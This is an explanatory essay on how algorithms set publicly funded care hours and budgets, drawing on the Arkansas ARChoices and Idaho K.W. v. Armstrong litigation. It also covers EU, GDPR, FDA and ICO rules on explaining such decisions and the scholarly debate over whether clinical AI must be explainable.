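ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. It pays aides to wash, dress and feed people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the lawyers who fought the cuts to care hours, describes how the method for setting those hours changed. Until 2013, a nurse asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours each person received. After that, the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. From January 2016, the nurse only asked the questions, and an algorithm set the hours by sorting each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

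The algorithm was a long flowchart and did not learn from data. Only about 60 of the answers affected the result, and a one-point difference on a single answer could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the programme had lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, who had dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 to 32, as Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Other people gained hours, but the state published no figures on the size of the gains or losses.

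The state had a reason for the change. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The federal agency later refused to let nurses decide the hours again, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

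### What the trial exposed, and what the court required

Jacobs's case came to trial in October 2016. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, worked out her group from her assessment, and his result differed from that of the state's software. The software had put her in a less severe category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016).

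The supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had reduced care for about 19% of beneficiaries, although he did not consider the choice of version an error. A separate fault in the coding of cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few. According to Legal Aid's briefing, senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

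In its *Judgment* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Jacobs on her claim that the state had not given her adequate notice. The state could not cut her hours until it explained the specific reasons in writing, but Jacobs died 11 days after the judge ruled. The court rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria clear enough for people to know what they must prove, and the state could go on using the algorithm.

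In May 2018 a state court went further and barred the algorithm for everyone in the programme until the state adopted it properly. The public notice had not explained how significant the change in method was.

Ordinary appeals had been a poor way to find the software's faults. Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said that only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage had won, mostly on procedural grounds. Someone who knows only that her hours have fallen can argue that she needs more help, but she cannot point out that the software did not account for her diabetes.

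A related tool is now under dispute in Nebraska. Nearly 600 people there have had their funding levels cut, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. A petition published by the National Health Law Program (2026) concerns a man whose annual budget fell from $194,379.86 to $126,437.19. In it, his lawyers allege that the state relied on an edited version of his assessment and wrongly dismissed errors in it as inconsequential.

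### Idaho: a readable formula built on bad data

Idaho set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities using a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments. The formula was, in form, an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, but the state called the method a trade secret. The formulas became public only after an injunction, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs.

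According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the plaintiffs then found that the state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, about a fifth. It discarded some 1,300 as plainly wrong, and others lacked assessments or had identity numbers that matched nobody. One record gave a budget of $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was large enough, but the court replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

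The state knew it needed to recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. Its staff estimated that the formula gave 10–15% of people too little. Before the state abolished human review of the budgets, reviewers raised 62% of those they reconsidered. This shows that many of the people who objected had good grounds, but it is not an error rate for the whole programme, because people with the most doubtful budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

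By the time of the ruling, objecting had become very difficult. A manager could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which no rule defined, and people who lost received no explanation. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. The programme manager answered "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people without family or a paid advocate could appeal.

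Assessors also copied scores by hand from a 20-page booklet onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at their hearings, because a publisher owned the copyright.

The court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to fair procedure. It gave the state 90 days to produce plans for testing and improving the formula, defining "health and safety", letting people use the booklet in appeals, and finding each person a competent representative. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a federal judge later refused to let Idaho withhold the manual for another assessment tool. According to the organisation's summary in November 2025, Idaho had still not introduced a fair new system.

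### Reasons that a person can dispute

The Idaho court also rejected the state's proposed letter to people whose budgets had fallen. The letter let an assessor tick a box stating that she had "verified" an improvement, for example in someone's ability to dress, without explaining how. If she had relied on another person's comments, the recipient would not know what to challenge.

Suppose the council in the invented service cuts a man's home help from 14 hours a week to nine. If it tells him only that an approved tool has recalculated his hours, he has nothing to check. It would be better to write: "Last year you needed someone to lift you on and off the toilet. This year we recorded that you need only supervision. We relied on a phone call with your daughter on 3 March." He could then reply that she was describing a good day, or that the call was about his wife.

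This letter works as an error check because it compares two records, names the entry that changed and gives its source. It would not have exposed the fault in Jacobs's case, where the software chose the wrong group even though the answers could all have been correct. To find that fault, someone outside the department needs to get the rules and the person's answers and recalculate the result. Neither check can show whether nine hours is enough for people in his group, which is a decision about policy and money.

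People mostly dispute errors that leave them worse off. The woman of 78 could lose her case manager if she reports that her sister has moved in, so she has a reason not to report it. People too ill to write a letter won't appeal either. A service should therefore treat each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault, and look for the same fault in the cases of people who never complained.

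### Rights in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The organisation that used the system must provide them. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

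It covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A council's tool for home-care hours fits this description well. The invented service's risk score probably does too, if a public body uses it to decide who gets a case manager.

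Article 86 does not cover most AI systems regulated as medical devices, because they usually count as high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products rather than under Annex III. It would cover a device that is also listed in Annex III, such as one for triaging emergency patients. A patient could therefore have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of her home-care hours but not of an AI-supported diagnosis.

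The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

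The General Data Protection Regulation already lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision made solely by automated means. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check.

The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to the counterfactual Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Idaho's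 blanket refusal would not have met this standard.

The word "solely" limits the right, since a nurse or council officer usually signs the decision. But in a 2023 credit case, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. A decision may therefore still fall under the rule if an officer approves whatever the tool produces.

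### The American rule for professionals

Under American law, a supplier's software for advising health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which concerns explanation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

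In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance recommends that suppliers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, logic, underlying data and test results. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, which would help a case manager more than most charts of SHAP values. Software that advises on urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the professional has no time to review the advice.

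The exemption gives suppliers a good reason to show their sources. But whether software qualifies depends on what it is designed to let professionals do, and the experiments with clinicians suggest that many will not notice an error even when they have the chance. The exemption also gives patients no right to see anything. A tool that only allocates hours of publicly funded care is probably not a medical device, so for people in Jacobs's position the constitutional right to fair procedure matters more.

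### Six kinds of explanation for one person

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes six kinds of explanation. The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* shows how a hospital might use them. For the woman of 78, they could look like this:

| Kind | What the service could tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | "We estimate that 45 in 100 people like you will have an emergency admission within a year. Your recent hospital stay raised this most. If our records said you lived with someone, the figure would be 26, below our limit of 30." |
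| Responsibility | "Your case manager decided to contact you. She can correct your record, and this is her number." |
| Data | "The hospital told us about your stay. Your family doctor's list shows ten medicines. An assessment last year said that you live alone." |
| Fairness | "The score predicts hospital admissions, so it may underestimate the needs of people who avoid hospital. We check it against district nurses' notes." |
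| Safety and performance | "Last year we expected 120 admissions among the 300 people we selected, and there were 90. We do not yet know whether our help prevented some or the scores were too high." |
| Impact | "We are offering you a case manager. You can refuse without losing any other care." |

In the cancer example, a clinician first explains the rationale, impact, responsibility, and safety and performance face to face. Explanations of the data and fairness follow on paper or in an app. That order suits a scan, because the patient cannot tell whether the image is accurate. In integrated care, the data should be explained first, because the woman can see at once that "lives alone" is out of date.

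In its example, the ICO also calls highlighted areas on a scan an intuitive way to help patients understand. This seems too optimistic, because heatmaps did not reliably help even doctors recognise a biased model.

### What lay people understand

Explanations can help people without medical training, at least in a simple task. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 online workers whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. One group worked without AI, a second saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the participants were unsure of themselves.

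Participants whose first impression was wrong were more likely to correct it when they saw an explanation, even if the AI was wrong too. Genc and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a weak explanation makes people doubt a conclusion they share with the system. The result is encouraging, but contesting a decision often requires people to keep a correct first view when the system disagrees. Jacobs's son, for example, was right that his mother needed more care, and he had to hold on to that view against an official result.

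The participants were also judging other people's reports, with nothing at stake and only two possible answers. In the Idaho case, by contrast, a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice, and that none could prepare an appeal without a great deal of help. For them, a clearer chart would achieve less than a person who explains the decision and helps them reply. A service can test its explanations by asking a few recipients to say in their own words why their hours changed and what they could do about it.

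### Is an explanation of the system necessary?

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that patient-centred care needs explainable systems. Their best argument is that a system designed to maximise survival may give poor advice to a patient who cares more about reducing suffering, and neither the patient nor the doctor can correct for this unless they know what the system prioritises. An explanation also lets a doctor who disagrees with the system examine the basis for its output, rather than having to defer to it or ignore it. Without an explanation, doctors may follow the output to protect themselves from blame.

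Amann and colleagues concede that explanations help mostly with systematic errors and much less with random ones, and that good performance may be enough where no explanation is possible. Their hope that explanations will reveal bias is less convincing, given how researchers found bias in the care-management algorithm.

The bioethicist Melissa McCradden and colleagues argue that a clinician can make a sound and defensible decision without an explanation of the model. Their case is strong when the doctor has other evidence. She can examine the patient, read the test results, ask what the patient wants, and consider how well the system has performed for similar people. If she can justify the treatment on these grounds, an explanation of the model adds little. It may even do harm if it misrepresents how the model works and makes wrong advice more persuasive. Doctors already use laboratory tests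 without such explanations, and Amann and colleagues themselves point out that an individual test result can't be explained the way an AI prediction can.

Both sides want systems to be tested properly and expect doctors to give patients reasons. They disagree about whether those reasons must include how the system reached its output. The answer depends largely on how much justification would remain if the professional could not mention the output. For a patient with chest pain, the doctor could still cite the heart tracing, the blood tests and her own examination. Nothing would have remained to justify Jacobs's 35 hours, because the nurse no longer had any say in the number.

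McCradden's position is therefore persuasive when a professional can weigh the system's advice against other evidence, but much weaker when the output determines what a person receives. The system's rule is then the reason for the decision, so withholding the rule means giving no reason. Richard Eppink, the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, said, "You have to be able to understand what a machine did." Fries called that argument "really strange", according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Fries has a point that a complicated method can distribute care more accurately than a simple one, but when software applied his own algorithm incorrectly, the state's staff could not tell.

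Amann's argument about values applies in both situations, but it requires less than an explanation of each score. If the system proposes a care home for the 78-year-old woman, she needs to know that it is designed to keep her out of hospital and that it had no information about her wish to stay in her own flat. Her case manager can explain this in two sentences, without SHAP.
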